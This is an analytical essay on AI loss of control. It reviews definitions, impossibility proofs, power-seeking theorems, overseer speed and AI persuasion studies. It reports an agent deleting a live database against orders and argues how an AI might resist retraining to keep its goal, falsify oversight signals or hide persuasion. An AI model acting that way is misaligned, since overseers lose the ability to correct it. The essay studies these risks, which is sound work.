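Governments have started to write loss of control into law, but definitions of it differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term only for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

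*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database after someone had told it to change nothing. The incident fits the European definition because the agent was clearly not following directions, but it doesn't fit the other one because people regained control easily.

To sort out the confusion, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the cost. They propose three degrees:

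| Degree | What happens | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in losses |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Above that figure, but short of permanent catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm | Human extinction, for example |

The $1.4 billion is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold that the US government used in 2011 to decide which cyberattacks on data count as national events. The scale is meant to combine how severe an event is with how hard it is to stop. But Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so their chart plots one quantity against itself.

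Money also measures harm better than it measures control. If machines that nobody could overrule gave everyone a comfortable life, people would have lost control permanently at no economic cost. Stix and colleagues leave out such cases as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes them, and accepts that a permanent loss might marginalise humanity without causing its extinction. It uses the International AI Safety Report's newer definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

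According to the 2025 report, passive loss of control can happen because AI systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or because nobody has a good enough reason to oversee them. The report adds that in the active form, someone may have designed or told the systems to undermine human control, but researchers have mostly studied cases where nobody did.

### Whether a controller must understand what it controls

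A theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 seems to support Harari's third step. The theorem states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Chin and colleagues take this to mean that decision-makers need a model good enough to judge what their interventions will do.

Such a model can be very simple. A list that pairs each outside temperature with the right heater setting is enough to keep a room at 20 degrees, even though it doesn't explain why heat leaks through walls. "Following" an AI system can mean any of four abilities, and the theorem requires only one of them, which is some ability to predict the things that matter to the goal.

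A rider can control a horse much stronger than she is without knowing how its muscles work. She has learned how it responds to the reins and to leg pressure, and she feels the result of each signal almost at once. This feedback loop works well, partly because people have spent thousands of years breeding horses that are willing to be ridden. It can still fail if the horse panics, but a horse doesn't behave well for years in order to gain trust and then escape.

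A patient under anaesthetic can't monitor or correct her surgeon, and might not understand the operation even if she could see it. She chose the operation and could have refused it, but once it begins she relies on others who can judge surgeons, such as the hospital, the licensing board and the doctor who gave a second opinion. They are useful because they don't all share the surgeon's mistakes. A second opinion on an AI's decision from another copy of the same model would be much less useful.

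People overseeing advanced AI would be in a position most like that of a bank regulator. The bank's staff know more about its loans than any inspector does, and they may have reasons to hide the bad ones. The regulator makes the bank keep a reserve against losses, checks a sample of the loans and can withdraw the bank's licence. These controls are only as good as the information the regulator gets. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate some of the reserves they needed.

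It also depends on the bank having something to lose. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) cites an essay in which Daniel Dennett doubted that people could hold an advanced AI system to a contract, because there would be no "penalty for promise breaking". Prison or the loss of one copy would do little to deter a system with copies in many places.

A controller can manage a system without fully understanding it, but needs some reliable signals and a response that works. A superintelligence would be dangerous if it could falsify the signals or block the response. Whether it could do either depends partly on how much power intelligence brings, which we can't determine by defining control.

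### A proof from the halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes, and some programs never do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checking program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. For any proposed checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about that program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong if an author looks up her own entry and does the reverse.

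Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's result to argue that no program can reliably contain a superintelligence. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and says correctly whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
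3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm then carries out a command that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and never harms anyone if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "yes", T halts, and if the answer is "no", it doesn't.
6. Harm could then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm can't exist.

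For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test the even numbers in order and open the gates of a dam if it ever found an exception. To decide whether this program was harmful, Harm would have to settle the conjecture. To judge similar programs, it would have to settle every other question of the same form.

To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program a computer can, and that the state of the world could contain any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can decide, in every case, whether to let a superintelligence act.

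### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is correct but much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that gets every possible program right, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless, and the theorem leaves open the possibility that some superintelligent program could also be proved safe.

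The paper's example of busy beavers illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program that runs as long, or writes as much, as any program of its size can before halting. No general method can identify them all. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out that nobody had settled the case of five-state machines, which are programs of ten instructions. About 40 of these machines were still unresolved. An online group of researchers and amateurs settled the case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This is encouraging because it shows that particular cases can be settled, but they can be very hard even for programs far smaller than an AI model.

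The paper's definition of containment is also very demanding. A superintelligence counts as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A cautious gatekeeper could instead run only the programs it could prove harmless within an hour. It would never let a harmful program through, provided its description of harm was right, but it would refuse many harmless ones. The theorem shows that perfect safety requires some needless refusals. People could lose a lot that way, especially if the gatekeeper refused every useful system, but the theorem doesn't show that it would have to.

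The proof is about predicting harm before a program runs, while control usually includes acting after it has started. A guard who can't predict whether HaltHarm will ever reach its last command can still watch for that command and block it. This would be easy in the proof, because the harm comes from a single labelled instruction. But an AI system could in practice do damage through a long series of ordinary emails and payments, and that harm would be hard to recognise.

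The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either, so it applies equally to word processors and games. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway because experience gives them good reason to be confident. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would carry over to systems that learn and adapt. Their worry is reasonable, but it is based on what such systems might do, not on the halting problem.

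### Systems built to be provable

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, so they propose building only systems that are safe by construction. Engineers could start with a few components that provably have the property they want, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many safe systems, but it excludes most possible programs.

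They also want every system to finish in a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does this each time it produces an output, because it performs a set number of operations such as addition and multiplication. In principle, someone could check it by trying every input. But there are more possible 40-character messages than atoms in the observable universe, so Melo and colleagues instead suggest adding a second program, the judge, which examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default.

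The guarantee is only as good as the judge. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a filter keeps the answer between 0 and 1. The filter never fails, but it doesn't help determine whether the picture shows a cat. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Agents add another difficulty, because a judge could approve each of 300 steps without detecting their combined effect.

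Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that verifying one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but would not be enough. An AI system with general intelligence could rewrite itself, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having another AI system supervise it would not solve the problem, because a capable enough supervisor would be just as general and would need a supervisor too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, which no longer change what they do, can be given a lasting certificate of safety.

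Again, the theorem covers every possible rewrite, but engineers could choose which rewrites to allow. They could require a proof that each new version keeps the safety property. The program that checks the proof wouldn't have to be a general intelligence. Lean, the proof-checking language used for the recent results in mathematics, verifies arguments that its designers could never have found. Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of restriction as a sacrifice of generality, and it would block some real improvements. Nobody knows how much would be lost, because nobody has written down a safety property for a general AI system that is both precise enough to prove and close enough to what people mean by "safe".

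### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy doesn't rely on any single theorem. He starts with the burden of proof. He writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable ones before spending years on it, yet nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled even in principle. His paper quotes a reply from Paul Christiano, who thinks the failure to solve the problem so far is only weak evidence that it can't be solved. Engineers have also built many things, including aeroplanes, without first proving that they could.

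Yampolskiy then focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If people could control that, he reasons, they could control any easier case. This is true, but failure in the worst case wouldn't show that the easier cases are hopeless. He accepts that some types of control may be possible in certain situations. He expects technological progress to force people to face the hardest case eventually, which is a forecast about what people will choose to build.

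Another argument, which he quotes from an earlier author, is about controlling all AI systems at once. If a company made a provably safe system, someone could still copy it, remove the safety features and release a version that nobody could recall. Someone else might build an unsafe system independently. Both are real possibilities, so a safe design doesn't prevent other people from using unsafe ones. This supports Harari's call for cooperation, but it doesn't show that the company has lost control of its own system.

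Yampolskiy thinks that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe. His most important premise is that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. If a machine ran for long enough, even a small yearly risk would add up to a large one. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63%. But if better methods cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the chance over the century would be 1%. Nearly everyone would prefer the second system, even though it isn't perfectly safe either. Requiring certainty also doesn't settle whether people should build a superintelligence, because that decision depends on the size of the risk and what they would gain by taking it.

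Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, observed that people use "impossible" in two senses. It can mean that someone has proved from stated axioms that a thing can't be done, or just "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had only ever used it in the second sense. Yampolskiy sets out to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense, but he admits that the earlier impossibility claims he collected lack proof or rigour. The theorems in this area prove only that perfect control is impossible. This leaves a serious argument that control is very hard and that nobody knows how to achieve it.

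### The argument from all possible worlds

Rudnick claims that it is logically impossible for humans to control a superintelligence. If so, they could not do it in any possible world, however different from ours. The argument has ten steps but relies mainly on three premises. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Controlling it means limiting what it can do. Anyone who limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. So if humans controlled a superintelligence, at least one human would be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

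The conclusion follows if limiting a superintelligence requires equal intelligence. Rudnick admits that this isn't true of minds in general. A parasitic fungus can make an ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, apparently by acting on the ant's muscles, without outwitting it. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, and says that the true reason they should be different is unknown. The restricted premise is a version of Harari's rule about chickens that excludes the known exceptions by definition.

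To support the premise, Rudnick cites two informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and, using only text, talked his human gatekeeper into letting him out. Rudnick also compares control to chess against an unbeatable program, where people can't win unless they cheat. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas people who build an AI system choose what it starts with. Any competent player with a king and a queen will beat a program that has only its king.

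Evidence about persuasion and chess can't show that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. A single counterexample would refute that claim. For example, a superintelligence could run on a computer with no connection to anything, beside a person who never looks at the screen and will switch the computer off in an hour. The machine would be useless, but the person would be limiting what it can do.

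Rudnick considers two better exceptions. Programmers might give a system a goal while it was still no more intelligent than they were, and it might keep that goal as it improved itself. A superintelligence might also agree to accept limits. Rudnick answers by changing the definition so that only "significant" control counts, meaning a limit that wouldn't exist without human action and that lasts as long as the AI does. A goal or an agreement might not last that long, because the system could change its mind or, even if it didn't want to, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory.

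By that standard, nobody controls anything that might one day fail, even a car with good brakes. The standard is also too strict for Rudnick's own view, which allows that an even greater superintelligence could control an ordinary one, because cosmic rays would threaten that control too. Yet the standard is also too easy to meet. The person beside the sealed computer meets it by destroying the machine after an hour, since she has then limited it for as long as it existed.

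### Control in degrees

The most direct reply to these arguments is that control is a matter of degree. Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who has it and over what. When a van takes an unplanned route, the delivery company has lost control of the route, perhaps to the driver, but may still control whether parcels arrive on time.

Some social theorists reject the idea of control over complex systems. Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system or a public debate, and recommended observing how it works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is a fair description of imperfect control. A government that can reliably reduce unemployment by changing taxes has some control over the economy, even though it can't give the economy orders.

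Describing control as a matter of degree can understate the problem, because some losses make others impossible to repair. A company that loses track of one van can phone the driver, change the rules or buy a tracking system, because it still sets its own goals and has ways to act on them. Without those abilities, it couldn't regain the control it had lost elsewhere. With superintelligence, people could tolerate losing control of many particular decisions as long as they could still notice a mistake and change course. None of the proofs shows that they would lose this ability, but they might still lose it if an AI system could gain enough power over the people and institutions that would have to act.

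## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An AI system could take away people's ability to correct it only if it gained power over them. Harari thinks superior intelligence would be enough, since he knows of no case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes nearly the same claim but allows one exception. He told the BBC in December 2024 that a baby can control its mother because a great deal of evolution made that possible.

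Stuart Russell calls a similar worry "the gorilla problem". Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line too. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. Russell asks whether humans could keep their independence in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are.

The comparison between humans and gorillas leaves out how long humans took to gain the upper position. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were too few and too poorly equipped to threaten gorillas as a species. Human brains have changed little since then, but human power has grown enormously because each generation inherited more tools, knowledge and institutions than the last. Intelligence still mattered, since gorillas had just as long and accumulated almost nothing,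 but it brought power slowly, through what people accumulated. An AI system might not need so long, because its training starts with much of what humans have written.

Some critics reject the idea that one thing can be more intelligent than another. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that two researchers collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of them quite the same, and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. This is a fair objection to ranking chickens, gorillas and software on a single scale. It is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, because each cognitive task can have its own measure.

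### Weaker parties that stay in charge

In August 2025 Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a maternal instinct. The mother in his example feeds her baby at night because she wants it to thrive, and its crying only tells her when to act. She also decides when it has a bath and what it may put in its mouth, so the baby has a devoted guardian more than it has control. Such an instinct would be a form of alignment, and people would be relying on it to last.

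Roman emperors didn't have to outthink their generals to command them. Soldiers obeyed the emperor partly because they expected other soldiers to obey him, and each ambitious general had to worry about the rest. But this institution was fragile. Harari told Gardels that powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of emperors, while no emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution. He uses this history to warn dictators that an AI adviser would be their most dangerous subordinate yet.

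Shareholders rarely know enough to run the company they own. They control its managers through a board, auditors, pay linked to the share price, and courts that enforce the rules. These checks fail when managers control the information, as happened at Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts until it collapsed in 2001. Voters likewise know less than central bankers about interest rates, but the governments they elect appoint the bankers and can change the law under which they work. Experts also criticise one another in public, so voters don't have to find every mistake themselves.

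Parasites rely on a narrow advantage. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism, can reproduce sexually only inside cats. Rats that carry it lose much of their fear of the smell of cats, which makes them easier to catch. The parasite has no brain and doesn't need one, because it affects one behaviour that happens to matter and the rat cannot discover what is wrong.

These cases refute the rule if "control" means getting a stronger party to do something in particular, but they are less reassuring about superintelligence. In the three institutions, people control other people, and Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *My Childhood Role Model* that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee. Shareholders, for example, can hire auditors as clever as the managers. The baby and the parasite face larger gaps, but natural selection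 shaped both relationships over a very long time, and neither can control the stronger party's behavior in general. People who wanted to control a superintelligence would have to design something better in far less time, although they would have the advantage of designing the superintelligence too.

### Goals that make power useful

Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses together give a reason why a machine would want to overrule people, which comparisons with animals do not. The theses would apply even if no species had ever dominated another.

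Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and then do it. But a skilled fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. A machine could likewise predict every moral judgement people would make about its plan and use those predictions only to avoid getting caught. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which makes some goals far more probable than others.

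Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means serve nearly any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several such means in 2008, and Bostrom listed five in a 2012 paper: staying in existence, keeping one's present goal, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

Of these aims, keeping one's present goal matters most for correction. Suppose a system aims to maximise a shop's sales, and the owner plans to retrain it to reduce waste. The system can predict that retraining would lead to fewer sales, which is a bad outcome by its current goal. It therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, even if the new goal would be better for everybody.

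However, a system's reason to seek power can be too weak to act on. A system that has to book one train ticket by noon gains almost nothing from acquiring a data centre. A system with a larger goal may still do better by asking its owner for money than by stealing it, particularly if she would probably notice the theft and switch the system off. The argument that a system would seek power is strongest if it has an open-ended goal, a long time to pursue that goal and a good chance of winning a conflict. Greater intelligence could raise the chance of success enough to make the attempt worthwhile, though it doesn't create the motive.

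### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a given position as the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with nearly anything they might want.

In a simple example of the result, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, and the right door leads to a corridor from which the agent can reach any one of three other outcomes. The agent's goal gives each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1.

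- The four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best for one goal in four. For the other three quarters of goals, the agent should take the right door.
- The left door gives it an average value of 1/2. Behind the right door it can pick the best of three outcomes, which has an average value of 3/4. By Turner and colleagues' definition, the corridor therefore has more power.
- With 99 outcomes behind the right door, the agent should choose shutdown for only one goal in a hundred.

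The same result holds without random values. If someone writes down any four different values and shuffles them among the outcomes in every possible way, the right door is best in three quarters of the shuffles. The general theorem, which covers much more complicated worlds, is roughly that if one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another choice leaves open, plus others, the first is better for most goals. In the video game Pac-Man, avoiding the ghosts is better for most goals because a dead player has no further choices.

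The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how its world works, sees everything relevant in it and always chooses the best available action, but no real system does all three. In 2022 Turner and a co-author extended the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided their goals could be changed by adjusting a few settings.

A more serious objection is that the theorem is about "most" goals, and engineers don't pick goals at random. They could try to train a system to accept shutdown, which would give it one of the minority of goals that favour the left door. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often they would succeed. Turner has since argued that reward shapes a network's habits during training but doesn't necessarily become the finished network's goal, so a result about perfect pursuit of a reward may reveal little about language models.

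The number of outcomes also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the agent could choose to be shut down in the morning, afternoon or evening, and the model counted these as three outcomes, each door would be best for half of all goals. Dividing shutdown in this way is harder to defend in a realistic model, because a running system can bring about far more differences that people care about than one that is switched off.

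The theorem also uses "power" in a milder sense than usual. By its definition, a student who chooses a broad degree to keep several careers open is seeking power, though nobody else loses by it. The theorem implies a conflict with humanity only if the agent's options compete with people's. They do compete over shutdown, since only one side can make the final decision.

### Overseers who are too slow

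In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to the governments and companies that expect to gain it by building them first. He reasoned that owners who can neither follow nor correct what the agents do in their name no longer make the decisions that gave them power.

According to *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics* (Riley, 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to absorb information and complete tasks 10 to 100 times faster than people, and to run as millions of copies. While an overseer slept for eight hours, one copy working at 100 times human speed would do 800 hours of work, or twenty ordinary working weeks. Even at 10 times human speed, it would do two weeks' work. The overseer would wake up to a report on decisions that had already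 led to many others, and could read it only at human speed.

People do control some processes that run faster than they can think. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped cut the value of American shares by hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's software automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. People had written the rule for the pause beforehand, so nobody had to think faster than the programs. But the programs weren't trying to evade the rule, and the exchange knew what kind of event to look for. A superintelligent agent with a reason to resist could spend its 800 hours looking for harmful actions that no rule covered.

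Thinking faster also doesn't speed up everything an agent depends on. A system might design a drug in an hour and then wait years for the results of a trial. An agent that had to work through courts, factories or elections would spend most of its time waiting, which would give its overseers time to act. Aguirre's argument is strongest in software, finance and much of AI research, where the whole process takes place inside computers.

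### Intelligence without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the link between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, and is not a separate species. They think people can keep advanced AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

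They distinguish capability (what a system could do) from power (how far it can change its surroundings). Humans became powerful through tools and organisation. In a related 2022 paper, Andrew Jaegle and a co-author argue that the ability to perform tasks always belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, which may include language, technology and other agents. Harari's lawyer, who is helpless in the savannah, fits this view. If power comes from the surroundings, people can limit an AI system's power by restricting what the system may use. They can give it only the permissions a job needs, monitor it, and add fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong.

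In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor correct several misreadings of their view. They don't predict that AI will stop improving, but they expect its effects to arrive slowly even if it improves fast, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are well known. They argue that AI can't remove the most important limits by redesigning itself, because those limits lie outside the system. They add that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

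In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar view by a different argument. He argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that if it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and doubts that a single AI will outthink humanity.

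One reader replied that people need leaders like Stalin because humans have different abilities and interests, and somebody has to combine them. Thousands of copies of one AI model could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, and they might cooperate without a leader. If so, the group would be more like Britain than like Trevithick. But the copies would still need land, electricity and legal permission, which others would control at first.

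Scott Alexander, a writer who helped produce the forecast *AI 2027*, disputed a different part of the case, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. He argued that evolution never selected humans for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think that people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point. They don't think biology fixes human ability, because people get better with better tools, including AI.

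This reply protects the prediction, because a person who can use AI can always match it by copying its answer, but a person who does that leaves the deciding to the AI. So does the shop owner who follows every recommendation she receives. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* criticizes an interview on these grounds, because Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives who leave most of their big decisions to AI. A company run that way might look normal from outside, and its chief executive might still have the legal power to overrule the AI, but she would be less and less able to tell when she should.

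Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near that. AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, which suggests that self-improvement is closer than they expected. A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing.

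Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power still holds despite these objections. People can prevent a capable system from gaining power, and anyone who thinks such a system must end up in charge has to explain how it would overcome their safeguards. But safeguards work only if people adopt them, and customers are already giving agents access to their email and money because this makes the agents more useful. Each new permission removes part of the barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

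### The physicist and the ideologue

Harari's own account of history supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than he admits. He told Gardels that the most brilliant physicist can't build an atom bomb alone. She needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to build the reactor and farmers to feed them, and getting millions of people to cooperate takes a shared story. He said physicists therefore usually take their orders from experts in ideology, "the people who understand order", as they did in the Soviet Union.

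If power works that way, the rule about chickens is a poor guide to human affairs. Nuclear physics is about as hard as any subject people have mastered, but mastering it has not put physicists in charge of governments. A superintelligence that was brilliant only at science might likewise always work for politicians.

Harari answers that AI will also master language. Humans conquered the world with language, he said in London in October 2026, and now something can understand and generate it better than they can. "Everything made of words will be taken over by AI," he said, according to The Nerve. An AI system could then do the work of an ideologue as well as a physicist. He also thinks it would easily learn to manipulate a paranoid dictator, because courtiers have done so for centuries.

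### Persuasion under ideal conditions

Researchers have tested part of this answer by measuring how well AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between AI systems and people who had strong reasons to win. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

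The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 returned for another contest. Before it, they spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

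| Human persuaders | Average change in views, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points on average, and by the researchers' main estimate, no individual human did better. AI was also more persuasive when real money was involved. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

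In their most informative test, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims the AI made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more material rather than by better understanding the people it was talking to. The result fits Aguirre's emphasis on speed. It also gives Narayanan and Kapoor an example of a limit imposed from outside the AI, since a messaging service could cap the length and pace of automated replies.

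*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which language models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with changes in belief. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. The developer's choices therefore had a large effect on what the same persuasive skill could do.

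These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's general expectation that AI can far outperform trained people at only a few mental tasks. They don't settle the specific prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a tiny sacrifice that many people are glad to make.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

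### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for money. To find out what a chatbot could do in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks:

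- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- For another group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of change relative to the usual spread of opinion. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical vote for payments of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

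Hidden persuasion was limited mainly by a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to every group's chatbot, but 40% of the hidden-persuasion group still never saw basic income mentioned. The hidden messages, usually a few sentences in a discussion of something else, were also weak. Their estimated effect on the people they reached was about a fifth of that of the open conversation, and users who received more of them were no more persuaded than those who received fewer.

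Users in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If a company tried harder to persuade users, its efforts would be easier to detect and it would probably lose more customers.

A more determined attempt might still do better. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, which told it to be discreet, and didn't train a model specifically to persuade. They tested just one issue, and their users knew they were in a study. But the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to keep using the chatbot, which made persuasion easier in some ways than it would normally be.

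The two studies are compatible if we distinguish the ability to persuade from the ability to reach people. A system skilled at persuasion has little political influence if nobody asks it about politics. In the November 2026 essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli finds no sign outside experiments of the influence that the laboratory results would lead one to expect, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to the technology. Harari's history suggests a reason. The story of Jesus united billions of people by spreading over two thousand years with the help of cathedrals, schools and governments, rather than through one persuasive conversation, and most AI systems control nothing comparable.

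The experiments also don't show AI gaining power for itself, since a person chose what it would argue for in every case. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that power could go to the companies that decide which positions their models will defend, an outcome Aguirre thinks owners are wrong to expect. This is the nearer danger for now, because a company that already has millions of users can choose what its chatbot tells them, while no one has shown a chatbot using persuasion to pursue a goal of its own.

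But the subordinates of Roman emperors gained influence by advising one powerful person every day, not by changing average opinion. A minister or chief executive who constantly consults an AI system has the long, direct conversations with it that ordinary users in Velez and colleagues' study almost never had. She may also have rival advisers and more practice at resisting persuasion than a paid volunteer. Neither experiment tested how far an AI adviser could sway such a person over several months.

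## Evidence about control from today's AI systems

Persuasion is one of several abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control. Researchers have tested for most of the others too, but striking results may depend on the test's setup. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review that graded the existing evidence and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible".

### Nineteen studies and eight properties

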